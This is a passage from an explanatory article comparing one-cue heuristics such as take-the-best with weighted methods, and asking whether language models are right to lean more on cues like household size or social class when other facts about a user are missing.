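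Weeber and colleagues suggest that the models don't readily connect a name or a conversation with the identity it implies, which would make the identity less available, in roughly the sense used for small networks. They also suggest that a model may read an explicit statement of identity as a request to tailor the answer. In that case, tailoring it would be a reasonable response to what the user seems to want rather than a shortcut. The cue's position probably matters too, because the user's message comes after the system prompt and closer to the question.

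The effect sometimes changed direction depending on the cue. In one task, the models judged whether the writer of a Reddit post was at fault in a dispute, and their answers were compared with the Reddit community's. Agreement tended to be higher for Black users than for White users when an earlier conversation conveyed their race, but lower when the prompt stated it. The conversations also differed in content, so some of their effect may have had nothing to do with race. The models also recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age.

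None of these experiments withheld facts about the user's problem, so they can't show whether how a prompt conveys identity changes the size of the fallback. But they make it risky to generalise from a single wording. An investor might write "household size: 5", or mention three children and a mother who lives with them. Both describe the same household, but the recommended share of stocks could shift by quite different amounts.

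## When is judging by one cue the best policy?

Since the 1990s, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied *heuristics*, simple decision rules that ignore much of the available information. They found that a rule that uses a single cue can predict as accurately as methods that use every cue, and sometimes more accurately. This happens only under certain conditions, and the cue has to be the most valid one available rather than the most conspicuous. Critics reply that giving the less valid cues a little weight usually works better.

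### Validity and discrimination rate

Most of this research uses choices between two options, such as which of two cities has the higher rate of homelessness. A cue's *discrimination rate* is the share of all pairs in which it favours one option. Its validity is the share of those pairs in which the favoured option is correct.

Suppose a cue separates 40 of 100 pairs of cities and is right in 32 of those 40. Its validity is 32/40, or 0.8, and its discrimination rate is 40/100, or 0.4. Someone who used only this cue and guessed in the other 60 pairs would get about 62 right, which is 32 plus half of 60.

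Another cue might separate 90 pairs with a validity of only 0.65. On its own, it would do slightly better, with about 63.5 right. When someone uses both cues, checking the more valid one first, and the other only when the first can't decide, gives about 70 right answers, compared with about 65 in the reverse order. (Both figures assume that each cue works equally well whatever the other one shows.) The cue with a validity of 0.8 should come first because it is usually right when it decides, and it leaves the remaining pairs to the other cue.

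### Take-the-best, step by step

This is the idea behind take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed as a model of human judgment. The rule has four steps:

1. Rank the cues by validity, using past cases.
2. Look up the most valid cue for both options.
3. If it favours one option, choose that option and stop.
4. Otherwise, go to the next most valid cue and repeat. If no cues remain, guess.

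*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates judging by one cue with data on homelessness in US cities. In the paper's table, a 1 means the cue points to more homelessness. Rent control comes first because it has the highest validity, at 0.90.

| Cue, most valid first | Los Angeles | Chicago | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
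| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To judge whether Chicago or New Orleans has the higher rate of homelessness, the rule first uses rent control, which neither city has. It then uses vacant homes, which favour Chicago, and stops there, before reaching the warm climate that favours New Orleans. Chicago is the right answer, with 6,618 homeless people per million residents against 2,671 in New Orleans.

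### When the top cue is missing

Comparing Los Angeles with Chicago takes only one step, because rent control favours Los Angeles. If nobody knows which cities have rent control, the rule moves down its ranking to vacant homes. These are scarce in both cities, so the rule falls back on the next cue, climate, which is weaker but also favours Los Angeles.

Take-the-best uses the most valid cue available, regardless of which cue is most salient. Suppose it were comparing Chicago with New Orleans without figures for vacant homes, just after a front-page story described Chicago's shortage of public housing. It would still use climate next and choose New Orleans. That answer is wrong, and the public housing cue would have given the right one. But climate has the higher validity, so it should be right more often over many pairs.

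When a cue value is missing for only one option, take-the-best treats it as a 0. If one city is known to have rent control and the other's status is unknown, the rule chooses the first city. If one is known not to have it and the other's status is unknown, the rule moves on to the next cue. This is sensible if most cities lack rent control, since the unknown city probably does too. It makes less sense if the value is missing only because nobody mentioned it.

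Like the fixed rules described earlier, take-the-best can give a cue more influence when facts are missing. In the example of the 100 pairs, the second cue separates 90 pairs. When the more valid cue is available, take-the-best checks it first and uses the second cue only on the 60 pairs still undecided, where it decides 54. When the more valid cue is missing, the second cue decides all 90. This increase would be a bad sign if the second cue were not the most valid one left.

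### A contest over 20 environments

In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein measured how ignoring most of the cues affects accuracy, using 20 sets of real data that they called environments. The subjects included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, obesity and school drop-out rates. Each environment had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues.

Take-the-best had three competitors. *Minimalist* also decides by one cue, but it checks the cues in random order. *Tallying* chooses the option with more cues in its favour. Multiple regression estimates a weight for every cue, accounting for how the cues overlap. The researchers fitted each method to one part of the data, then tested it on that part and on new cases.

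Gigerenzer and colleagues report that in the homelessness data, regression was the most accurate method for the cities it had learned from, but take-the-best was the most accurate for new ones. The pattern held on average across the 20 environments. Take-the-best predicted new cases better than tallying or regression, and it looked up fewer than a third of the cues. Minimalist was not far behind tallying and regression, which used every cue.

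Martignon and Laskey compared take-the-best with a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another. The network was only about three percentage points more accurate on average, though it needed days of computing time.

The result for regression is puzzling because regression had all the information that take-the-best used and more. Two conditions explain much of it. In some environments the weaker cues can't change the answer, and in others there are too few past cases to learn how much weight to give them.

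### A leading cue that the others can't outvote

Suppose a judge adds up four yes-or-no cues with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. An option with only the first cue scores 8, while an option with only the other three scores 7. Likewise, 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. So when two options differ, the one favored by the cue with the largest weight among those that differ always scores higher. Weights like these are called *non-compensatory* because the lower-weighted cues, even combined, can't make up for a higher-weighted one.

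With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, an option that has only the leading cue scores 4, and a rival with the second and third cues scores 5. The weighted sum now chooses the rival, but take-the-best still chooses the first option.

Martignon and Hoffrage proved in 2002 that take-the-best performs exactly as well as a weighted sum with non-compensatory weights in the same order. If those are the best weights for an environment, no weighted sum can do better than take-the-best. However, only 4 of the 20 environments in the contest had such weights. The theorem also shows only that the two methods tie, so it explains why ignoring the lesser cues did no harm in those four environments, but not why take-the-best performed better overall.

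Judging by the strongest cue alone is the best policy when that cue outweighs all the others combined. If cues err independently, Bayes' rule gives each one a weight equal to the log-odds of its validity. Cues with validities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6 have weights of 2.20, 1.10 and 0.41. The first outweighs the other two together, so the judge can safely ignore them whenever the first favors an option. With validities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. When the two weaker cues agree against the strongest, they are right about 58% of the time, so take-the-best picks the less likely answer by following the strongest cue.

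The theorem also requires cues that are either present or absent. With graded cues such as income, take-the-best uses only which option is higher, not by how much. This is explicit in the version in Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. A difference of one dollar would count as much as one of $100,000. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, tried a version that learns how large a difference must be before the cue counts. It was considerably more accurate on data about cars' fuel consumption, but slightly less accurate on homelessness and professors' salaries.

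The number of cues matters too. Telling N objects apart takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no cues, or about 5.6 for 50 cities. Gigerenzer and colleagues call information *scarce* when there are no more cues than that, so five or fewer for 50 cities. In most small environments with scarce information, take-the-best is more accurate than tallying, because tallying has few cues to correct a mistake. As cues become plentiful, the advantage shifts to tallying. Even if every cue is sometimes wrong, tallying becomes perfect once it has every possible cue of that kind.

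### Learning from too few cases

The other explanation concerns how well a method can learn its weights. A method's average squared error on new cases has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is the error a method makes on average across possible samples of past cases, because its assumptions don't match the world. *Variance* is how much its predictions would change if it had learned from a different sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton argued in 2009 that heuristics can succeed because ignoring cues reduces variance more than it increases bias. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (2012), Brighton and Gigerenzer use this argument to reject the traditional view that heuristics save effort at the expense of accuracy.

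Ignoring a lesser cue can be better than estimating its weight from a few past cases. Suppose the cue has a true weight of 0.2, and an unbiased estimate of that weight from n cases has a variance of 1/n. Ignoring the cue sets its weight to 0, which has no variance but a squared bias of 0.2², or 0.04. With 20 cases, the estimate's variance is 0.05, so ignoring the cue is better. Estimating the weight becomes better once there are more than 25 cases.

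Real data can show the same reversal. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the house-price data from the contest and found that take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that when methods learned from only a small sample of cities, take-the-best nearly always beat more elaborate methods at comparing the sizes of the remaining cities. Peltola and colleagues' probabilistic version of take-the-best beat logistic regression on three datasets, but on the fourth and largest, logistic regression did better at every sample size except the smallest.

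When there are too few cases, ranking cues by validity can also work better than searching for the best order. Validity is a crude basis for ranking because it ignores overlap, so the second cue may mostly repeat the first. Martignon and Hoffrage tested whether a better ranking would help, using nine cues to compare the populations of 83 German cities. They searched all 362,880 possible orders of the cues for the one that worked best on half of the cities, then applied it to the other half. Over 100 random splits, the best order for the first half predicted the second half less accurately than the ranking by validity did.

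Someone still has to work out the validities, and critics say the heuristic looks simple only because it leaves out this work. Validities come from counting right and wrong calls over many past pairs, which may be more than a person could do. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010) reply that people needn't always learn the cue order for themselves, and that when they do, their limited experience keeps the calculation small. They used computer simulations to test whether the rule stays accurate when people learn the order from limited experience. The objection matters for the fallback because a judge with the wrong order gets little of the benefit. Minimalist, which doesn't use an order, was less accurate than take-the-best in the contest.

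### Recognising a name

The *recognition heuristic*, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer set out in 2002, needs no facts about the options. If a person recognises only one of two options, and recognition tends to go with what they are trying to predict, they should choose the option they recognise. Take-the-best can use this as its first step. If the person recognises neither option, they guess, and if they recognise both, they go on to the other cues.

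Judging by recognition alone can make a less knowledgeable person more accurate. Imagine someone who recognises 50 of 100 cities and has to say which city in each pair is larger. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,500 contain one recognised city, 1,225 contain two and 1,225 contain none. Suppose recognition is right 80% of the time, the person's other knowledge is right 60% of the time when they recognise both cities, and they guess when they recognise neither. They would get 2,000 + 735 + 612.5 pairs right, or about 68%. Someone who recognised all 100 cities, and whose other knowledge was no better, would get only 60% right because they could never use recognition.

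Judging by recognition alone is the best policy only when recognition is a better guide than the person's other knowledge and the person is partly ignorant. An experiment with shares that Collins describes in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* seems to fit. Portfolios of German companies that people recognised beat the market indices, whether those people were German or American, experts or laypeople. Portfolios of US companies that Germans recognised also beat the indices, but portfolios of US companies that Americans recognised did not. Americans may have recognised too many US companies for recognition to be informative. The experiment took place only once, in a rising market, so the results could also be luck.

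A famous name can be a good cue if fame correlates with the quality being judged. This heuristic doesn't apply as neatly to a language model, because both names being compared probably appeared in its training text, so it can't use recognition to tell them apart.

### Is it better to ignore a cue or give it less weight?

Parpart and colleagues accept that heuristics can beat regression but dispute the reason. They think ordinary regression loses because it relies too heavily on a small sample, and that ignoring information corrects this only crudely.

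Their argument starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

squared errors on past cases + θ × the sum of the squared weights

When θ is 0, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards 0, so a cue needs stronger evidence from the data to get a large weight. In Bayesian terms, θ sets the strength of a *prior* belief, held before seeing the data, that the weights are small.

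Parpart and colleagues also assumed that the judge already knows which way each cue points, for example that a higher league position doesn't make a football team less likely to win. They then proved that as the prior grows stronger without limit, all the weights shrink towards 0 but become equal relative to one another. A choice between two options depends only on the weights' relative sizes, so the result is tallying. They proved that take-the-best, too, is the limit of Bayesian inference under an infinitely strong prior.

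Heuristics and regression are therefore opposite ends of a range. Parpart and colleagues tested models across that range, from ordinary regression to tallying, on the same 20 environments. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every environment and at every training sample size.

The example of the lesser cue shows why. The judge can multiply the cue's estimated weight by a number between 0 and 1, rather than ignoring the cue or using the full estimate. With 20 cases, the best multiplier is 0.44, which gives a squared error of 0.022, compared with 0.04 for ignoring the cue and 0.05 for using the full estimate. With 100 cases, the best multiplier is 0.8, and the error is 0.008, compared with 0.04 and 0.01. The best multiplier gives a lower error than either alternative for any true weight other than 0.

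The best multiplier depends on the true weight, which the judge doesn't know, and the best strength for the prior varies between environments. The simulations show that a better compromise exists, but a judge still has to find it, and a poor choice could do worse than the heuristic. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2022) offers one way to combine the approaches. It first fits take-the-best or tallying to the data, then pulls the regression weights towards that solution instead of towards 0, so that enough evidence can still override the heuristic.

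Regression may have lost the original contest partly because, with small samples, it sometimes gets a cue's direction wrong, which is worse than ignoring the cue. When Parpart and colleagues gave both methods the direction of each cue in their simulations, regression outperformed tallying. The heuristics regained their advantage when every method had to learn the directions from the training cases.

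This sets a stricter standard than take-the-best does. A judge with little experience may be right to rely heavily on one cue, but ignoring other relevant facts in the prompt usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Stopping early when the evidence may be unreliable

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) gives a different reason for using few cues, which applies when an agent doesn't know how reliable its evidence is. The argument uses *active inference*, a neuroscience theory in which an agent chooses the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*. This score reflects both how good the agent expects the outcome to be and how its beliefs will change.

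In Bogdan's model, one unknown number, the *precision*, sets how reliable the agent's prior beliefs and all its cues are. Each new cue tells the agent something about the question, and it also changes what the agent believes about the precision. The score counts the former as a benefit and the latter as a cost:

net benefit of the k-th cue = information about the question − information about the precision

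The benefit shrinks with each cue, because later cues mostly repeat earlier ones. If the agent is uncertain enough about the precision, the penalty for using another cue stays above some minimum, so it eventually exceeds the benefit and the agent should stop. Bogdan checked this numerically with 30 cues. The best policy was to use all 30 when the variance of the agent's beliefs about the precision was 0.05, but to stop after five when it was 2.0.

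The theorem gives only limited support to one-cue judgment, because five cues are far fewer than 30 but still more than one. In a simpler version of the model with yes-or-no cues, stopping after exactly one cue was strictly the best policy in only 40 of 1,875 settings. Most of these had one nearly perfect cue and several that were little better than guessing. In the other settings, the agent should have used every cue or none.

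Bogdan also proves that the agent makes exactly the same choices as take-the-best if each cue's log-odds exceed the sum of those below it. But this is the non-compensatory condition again, under which later cues can't change the choice, so an agent that used every cue would also match take-the-best. The result therefore doesn't depend on uncertainty about precision.

A more basic problem is that the theorem penalises an agent for learning about its own reliability. An agent that cared only about being right would lose nothing by learning this, and could disregard a cue that turned out to be useless. Bogdan acknowledges that the result no longer holds if the agent maximises expected utility instead. The theorem therefore shows that stopping early gives a better score on expected free energy, not that it gives more accurate answers.

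### Longer reasoning and questions without answers

Bogdan tested the idea by asking seven language models 45 questions under five instructions about reasoning. The models were Phi-3.5, Mistral 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The instructions ranged from answering directly to reasoning in about 15 steps, or at any length. Asking each model every question five times under each instruction produced 7,875 answers.

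Of the 45 questions, 31 were meant to have no answer that anyone could work out. Twenty of these asked for forecasts of unprecedented events, such as which two powers would first sign a binding treaty on AI safety. Nine concerned invented things, and two were strategic dilemmas. For all 31, the correct response was the option "cannot be determined". The other 14 were control questions about arithmetic and probability.

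On the questions without answers, the models chose "cannot be determined" 77.1% of the time when they answered directly and 64.4% of the time, on average, when they reasoned first. After adjusting for differences between models and questions, Bogdan estimates a drop of 17.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 25.5. Bogdan had registered the prediction of a drop, with a minimum of 6 points, before collecting the data. On the control questions, reasoning lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

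The effect was clear in all three Qwen models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of it, but neither result was conclusive on its own, and the result for Mistral was unclear. Phi-3.5 showed the opposite effect, although its accuracy on the control questions fell by more than 20 points when it reasoned, which may explain the reversal. In a stricter analysis that let the effect differ between questions, the probability that reasoning was more harmful on unanswerable questions fell from almost 100% to 93.5%, just below Bogdan's threshold of 95%. All seven models are more than a year old, and none specialises in long reasoning.

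### Can reasoning steps stand for cues?

Bogdan connects the experiment with the theorem by treating each reasoning step as one cue, and describes this as a modelling decision. The decision is doubtful because a cue in the theorem is a new observation of the world, while a reasoning step usually adds no observation. The model produces the step from the prompt and what it already knows. The number of steps may also differ from the number of cues, since a model could weigh eight facts in one sentence or write 15 sentences about household size alone.

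The theorem also assumes that the agent takes its cues in order of validity, but a model won't necessarily write its best reason first. Whether the model reasoned at all seems to have mattered more than how long it reasoned. Accuracy dropped by 10.6 points when the model went from answering directly to reasoning in three steps or fewer, but by only about 2 more points when it reasoned in about 15 steps.

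Take-the-best chooses as soon as it finds one decisive cue. In the experiment, a model that did this would be marked wrong, because the only correct response was to decline to choose. The results show that reasoning can lead a model to give a definite answer when it should decline, which is an important failure, but they don't show that using fewer cues leads to better choices.

Some of the definite answers may have been reasonable. One benchmark question is whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4, … is a "fnobel" of order 1, where a fnobel is a made-up kind of sequence in which each term is at most (1 + 1/k) times the one before it. The definition doesn't explain what the order does, but the sequence satisfies the inequality, so "yes" is a defensible answer. In a pilot with Mistral 7B, Bogdan nevertheless treated "cannot be determined" as the correct answer.

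A more direct test of the theorem would keep the reasoning instruction the same and vary the number of facts in the prompt. The questions would need known answers, and the prompt would need to leave the facts' reliability uncertain. If the theorem applies to language models and stopping early improves accuracy, accuracy should fall as facts are added beyond the first few. It should not fall this way when the prompt states how reliable each fact is.

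## What do people do when information is missing?

People also give some facts more weight when others are missing, and psychologists have been testing possible reasons since the 1970s. When people choose between two options, a fact counts for more if they know it about both, and their guesses about the missing facts don't seem to explain this. Many people decide by a single cue even when they can see all the facts. The usual explanation is that this saves effort, but the evidence for it is mixed.

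### Options that share only some facts

In 1974, Slovic and MacPhillamy asked people to compare two high-school students and predict the difference in their college grades. Both students had a score on one dimension, such as English skills, and each had a score on another dimension that the other student lacked, such as quantitative aptitude for one and the need to achieve success for the other. People gave a dimension more weight when both students had a score on it. According to Kivetz and Simonson's *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice* (2000), people still did this when Slovic and MacPhillamy warned them about it, gave them feedback after each judgment or paid them to weigh the dimensions equally.

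Kivetz and Simonson studied the same tendency in about 3,000 people, most of whom were choosing between products. They designed sets of three options in which each pair shared a different attribute. One version used laptops from the late 1990s:

| Laptop | Speed | Memory | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unknown | 16 MB | 8 hours |
| B | 166 MHz | Unknown | 3 hours |
| C | Slower than B | More than A | Unknown |

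A buyer who goes by the shared attribute will choose A over B for its battery, B over C for its speed, and C over A for its memory. These choices form a circle, so no single ranking of the laptops can produce all three.

When separate groups chose from each pair, 62% preferred A to B, 64% preferred B to C, and 79% preferred C to A. Majorities can form a circle like this even when every individual is consistent, so the better evidence comes from 94 people who chose from all three pairs. Of these, 28% made the predicted circle and only one person made the opposite circle. The predicted circle was less common for yogurts (14%) and cordless phones (12%), but again almost nobody made the opposite one.

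This differs from the investor's situation, where an adviser with one client has no second option to compare. Kivetz and Simonson also had people rate each option separately, with both on the same page. The tendency still appeared, though it may have been weaker.

### Guesses and excuses

Imputation, or guessing the missing values, could explain these choices. If buyers assume that two laptops are about equal on any attribute not listed for both, they should choose based on the attribute that is. To test this, Kivetz and Simonson showed people all three laptops and only afterwards revealed that one was unavailable. Everyone now had the same information to guess from, but majorities still preferred the first laptop to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Buyers could still have assumed that each laptop matched its current rival on the missing attributes, but they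 would have had to change their guess about a laptop whenever its rival changed.

In another test, Kivetz and Simonson replaced the missing laptop values with middling ones. The circle of preferences reversed, because the laptop that was better on the shared attribute was now usually worse on the other two. If buyers had been filling the gaps with average values, they should have made these reversed choices from the start, which suggests they had not been.

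People noticed the gaps but judged them in a way that favoured the option they already preferred. When an option with a missing value was worse on the shared attribute, people's written explanations gave the missing value as a reason against it in 20% of cases and explicitly dismissed the gap in 1%. When the same option was better, the figures were 10% and 12%. One person choosing a health club with an unknown driving time wrote, "Usually driving time is not a problem for me." People may have written these explanations to justify a choice they had already made, so the explanations are weak evidence of how they decided.

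Choosing with incomplete information also affected later choices. Kivetz and Simonson had 348 people make two choices with the same shared attribute, then a third with nothing missing. In the third choice, people tended to favour the option that was better on the previously shared attribute. Changing which attribute was shared shifted the third choice by 26 percentage points for yogurts and 15 for laptops. With ten minutes of unrelated tasks in between, the shifts were 23 and 12 points, although the 12-point shift could be due to chance.

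### What to assume about a missing value

The best assumption about a missing value depends on why it is missing. Suppose half of all used cars have a good service record and half have a bad one, and sellers mention 80% of the good records but only 20% of the bad ones. Then 80% of the cars with no record mentioned have a bad one, so a buyer should treat a missing record as bad. If sellers left records out at random, half of the missing ones would be good, and the buyer should treat a missing record as average. If 90% of all cars had good records and sellers omitted records at random, assuming the most common value, a good record, would be right 90% of the time.

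Assuming that a missing record has the most common value can cause large errors when sellers hide bad records. In the first case, 80% of the records that buyers see are good. A buyer who assumed that the missing records were good too would be wrong about 80% of them.

In a simulation reported in *Adaptive mechanisms for treating missing information*, Garcia-Retamero and Rieskamp (2008) found that the treatment of missing values affected accuracy much more than the choice of decision rule did. People making a judgment may therefore gain more from asking why a fact is missing than from choosing between take-the-best and a weighted sum.

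They then tested people in two studies. Treating missing values as average was most accurate when the gaps were spread evenly across the options, while treating them as negative was most accurate when worse options had more gaps. People most often chose the policy that suited the environment. In three later experiments, people also used a cue's discrimination rate, which is how often the cue separates two options. If the rate is high and one option has the cue, the other probably doesn't. People relied on this when it was a good guide and otherwise used other information, such as how common the cue was. They did this whether the experimenters told them the rates or they had to learn them from experience.

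People can also guess a missing fact from a different cue. In a close parallel to the models' fallback, American voters used a candidate's lifestyle to judge where he stood politically, but usually only when they didn't know his party or policies (Dolan, 2026, *New study reveals how voters use nonpolitical signals to judge candidates*). Republican voters liked a candidate who stated neither but had a pickup truck, cowboy boots and a taste for Chick-fil-A as much as one who stated only his party.

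Voters seem to impute the missing party label from the pickup. This may be sensible, since some lifestyles are more common in one party than in the other. But Dolan cites research showing that Americans often exaggerate the social differences between the parties, so voters may rely on the pickup more than they should.

### Conspicuous cues and mental effort

In a larger replication of the murder-case experiment, which used new pictures, more people again combined the cues when the most conspicuous one was the least valid. In another experiment on judging from several cues, most people preferred to use a single cue when a visually salient cue was also the most valid.

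In a companion to that last experiment, researchers gave participants a second task to do at the same time, and the proportion who relied on one cue didn't change. The second task also slowed the people who relied on one cue more than it slowed those who combined cues. These results cast doubt on the idea, which psychologists have often assumed, that people use one cue because combining several is hard work. If that were the reason, busier people should rely on one cue more often. Bröder and Newell (2008) reviewed their own experiments in *Challenging some common beliefs* and also questioned whether combining cues takes more mental effort.

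One possible reason is that ignoring a conspicuous cue also takes effort. In the original murder-case experiment, people who used take-the-best were normally faster than those who combined the cues, but they were slower when the most conspicuous cue was the least valid. The replication did not find this pattern, so the explanation remains uncertain.

Other evidence does suggest that effort and memory matter. Bröder and Schiffer found in 2003 that people used take-the-best more often when they had to remember verbal cues than when the cues were on a screen. Kivetz and Simonson split people into two halves by how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. For one pair of yogurts, 81% of the half who enjoyed it less chose the yogurt that was better on the shared attribute, compared with 40% of the other half. When people rated the importance of each attribute before choosing, this tendency was also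 weaker in choices between laptops, though the results for yogurts were less clear.

### How many people decide by one cue?

Even when take-the-best would work well, many people look at more cues than it requires. Newell and Shanks tested this in 2003 with a simulated stock market in which participants paid for information about companies. Some stopped at the first cue that favoured one company, as the rule prescribes, but many bought more information before deciding. Take-the-best therefore describes how only some people decide, and only in some situations.

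Research on consumers supports this view. In *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich found that rules like take-the-best predicted choices better than a weighted sum did for a considerable minority of people, but not for most.

People's strategies also depend on what they know about the cues. In *Implicit Task Structure Guides Multi-Attribute Decision Making in Naturalistic Contexts*, Kara, Jagadish and colleagues gave 123 people everyday decision problems. A single-cue model best described their choices when they knew which cue mattered most, but a model with equal weights did better when they knew only which way each cue pointed. This adjustment is reasonable because people need a ranking of the cues to use take-the-best but not to use tallying.

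One-cue choices were more common in two large experiments on politics. In *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, Banavar and Bansak (2026) asked nearly 3,800 people to choose from pairs of immigrants to admit, Senate candidates and climate policies. Each option had six attributes, and each person made 30 choices on each topic. They then estimated which of four strategies best explained each person's choices. The table shows the average share for each strategy across the three topics in the first experiment.

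| Strategy | Options differ on every attribute | Options can match on some attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 53.7% | 44.6% |
| Weighted sum | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Tallying or guessing | 16.5% | 15.5% |

Because these choices have no right answer, "best" here means the attribute that matters most to the person. No information was missing, so the results don't show a fallback to one cue as information disappears. They are closer to the results for Ross and Lo's advisers, who relied mainly on risk tolerance when they had every fact.

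Two-thirds of the participants used different strategies for different topics when the options differed on every attribute, and about three-quarters did when some attributes could match. Few people, then, seem to rely on a single cue by temperament. Age, education and party were also weak predictors of who would use take-the-best.

The 53.7% probably includes some people who considered several attributes. A person who adds up all six will make the same choices as someone using take-the-best if the weights are non-compensatory. When Banavar and Bansak simulated such people, their method usually classified them as using take-the-best.

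The researchers used response times to look for a difference that the choices couldn't show. People whose choices fitted take-the-best tended to answer faster than those whose choices fitted a weighted sum. Allowing the options to match on an attribute changed response times only in the take-the-best group. This makes sense if these people were checking one attribute at a time, because they would have to move on to another whenever the first one matched.

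### Similar choices, different causes

Voters who judge a candidate by his pickup and models that judge an investor by household size both rely on a background detail when more direct information is missing, though not necessarily for the same reason. Human shortcuts are often attributed to limited effort or memory. In *Most Americans take shortcuts on complex political issues*, Kumar (2026) quotes Banavar as saying that human brains are "not the infinite computational machines" that fully rational choice would require.

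A model answering a short prompt doesn't have these limits in the same form. It doesn't have to remember the investor's income from an earlier screen, and eight facts are very little text for it to process. If limited capacity caused the fallback, the model would rely on one cue when the prompt contained too many facts to combine, but the fallback is strongest when the prompt contains the fewest facts.

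Some other model experiments involve limits closer to those people face. In Liu and Liu's experiment with long company reports, relevant facts lost influence although the model could still retrieve them. The shopping models had to pay for each fact, much as people have to spend time and effort finding information, but the experimenters set the price. Neither case explains why household size has more influence in a short prompt with nothing else to look up.

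Response times are also less useful for studying models. A typical language model that answers with a single letter, without reasoning first, does about the same amount of computation whether its answer depends on one fact or eight.

The human experiments suggest tests that don't depend on effort or memory. Researchers could give a model Kivetz and Simonson's three laptops, two at a time in separate conversations, and check whether its choices are circular. They could then show it all three laptops before withdrawing one. If its choices were still circular, differences in the information available for guessing the missing values couldn't explain the pattern, just as they couldn't for people.

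## Is the models' extra reliance on the cue justified?

A cue should often count for more when other facts are missing, because it may help to predict them. How much more depends on how strongly the cue correlates with the missing facts in the real population, and no experiment so far has checked this for household size or social class. In tasks with known answers, models rely partly on useful cues and partly on uninformative ones, such as which option the question mentions first. Even when a cue leads to an accurate guess, it can be unfair to judge an individual on that basis.

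### How much weight the cue should gain

Suppose the right share in stocks follows this rule:

equity = 60 + 4S − 1H

S is the investor's savings, in tens of thousands of dollars above or below the average. H is the household size, in people above or below the average. Each extra $10,000 of savings adds 4 percentage points, and each extra person subtracts 1.

Now suppose the investor doesn't mention savings. In this invented population, savings fall by $2,500, or 0.25 units, for each extra person. The best guess for S is therefore −0.25H, which gives

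equity = 60 + 4 × (−0.25H) − 1H = 60 − 2H

The weight on household size goes from −1 to −2. A household of five should now get a recommendation 8 points below that of a household of one, instead of 4 points below. In general,

gain in weight = effect of the missing fact × slope of the missing fact on the cue

The slope is how much the missing fact changes, on average, when the cue rises by one unit. If several facts are missing, their contributions add up. If some facts remain, the slope has to be calculated among people who are alike on those facts. Household size might predict savings fairly well in general but poorly among households with the same income and debts, so a prompt that states income and debts would justify a smaller gain.

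This equation has the same form as the earlier one for imputation, but it uses the real difference in the missing fact instead of the model's estimate. A model can impute savings and still get the weight wrong. If it estimated that savings fall by $7,500 per person, its weight on household size would be −4, twice what it should be.

The direction of the change can also be wrong. Larger households might have more savings, for example because more of them include two earners. If savings rose by $2,500 per person, hiding savings should bring the weight on household size to 0. If they rose by $5,000 per person, the weight should become +1, and larger households should get a higher recommendation.

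A doubling can therefore be correct, so the 2.16-fold rise in Balasubramanian's experiment isn't by itself evidence of an error. The change is justified if its size and direction match the real population.

The formula assumes that relationships are linear and that errors in both directions are equally bad. If holding too much in stocks does more harm than holding too little, a careful adviser who doesn't know a client's savings should recommend somewhat less stock to everyone, and even less to groups whose savings vary most.

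### What data would settle it

Researchers could test a model for consistency without knowing the right portfolio for anyone. They would first give the model the full details of a representative sample of real households and average its recommendations by household size. If it recommended an average of 8 points less in stocks for households of five than for households of one, a consistent model would show the same 8-point gap when given only the household size. A 20-point gap would mean that the model exaggerates the effect of household size when it lacks other information.

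The households could come from the US Survey of Consumer Finances. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports the latest results on income, net worth, assets and debt. The test needs all the facts about each household together, so published averages wouldn't be enough.

A representative sample could still mislead if people have reasons for leaving facts out. For example, someone who doesn't mention savings may have less saved than average. The best data would pair people's actual prompts with their actual finances.

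Researchers would need real student records to answer this question for social class. In college counselling, the label-only gap between low-income and affluent students was 0.89 points. That gap would be justified only if the same models scored low-income students' real records that much lower, on average, than affluent students' records. Adamczyk and colleagues gave every group the same invented records, which isolates the effect of the label but can't show how real records differ between groups.

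Researchers could check the models' answers to some questions against later outcomes. One question asks about a student's future, on a scale from the service industry to a professional career, and the answers could be compared with the jobs that students eventually got. Another asks for advice rather than a forecast, with options for what the counsellor should recommend ranging from going straight to work to attending a good university. Low-income students may go to university less often because they can't afford it, or because their teachers expected less of them. Adamczyk and colleagues cite research showing that teachers expect less of poorer students even when they perform equally well, and that these expectations affect long-term outcomes. A model that matched real outcomes exactly could therefore repeat the effects of earlier bias.

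Even without outside data, we can tell that real differences between racial groups can't justify the models' leniency towards labelled students with vague, negative descriptions, unless mentioning a student's background tells the model something else about the case. An unlabelled student could belong to any group, so their score should fall between the groups' scores, but all the racial groups scored higher. Nearly every American student is Black, Hispanic, Asian or White, so these groups can't all be above average.

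### A noisy answer about risk

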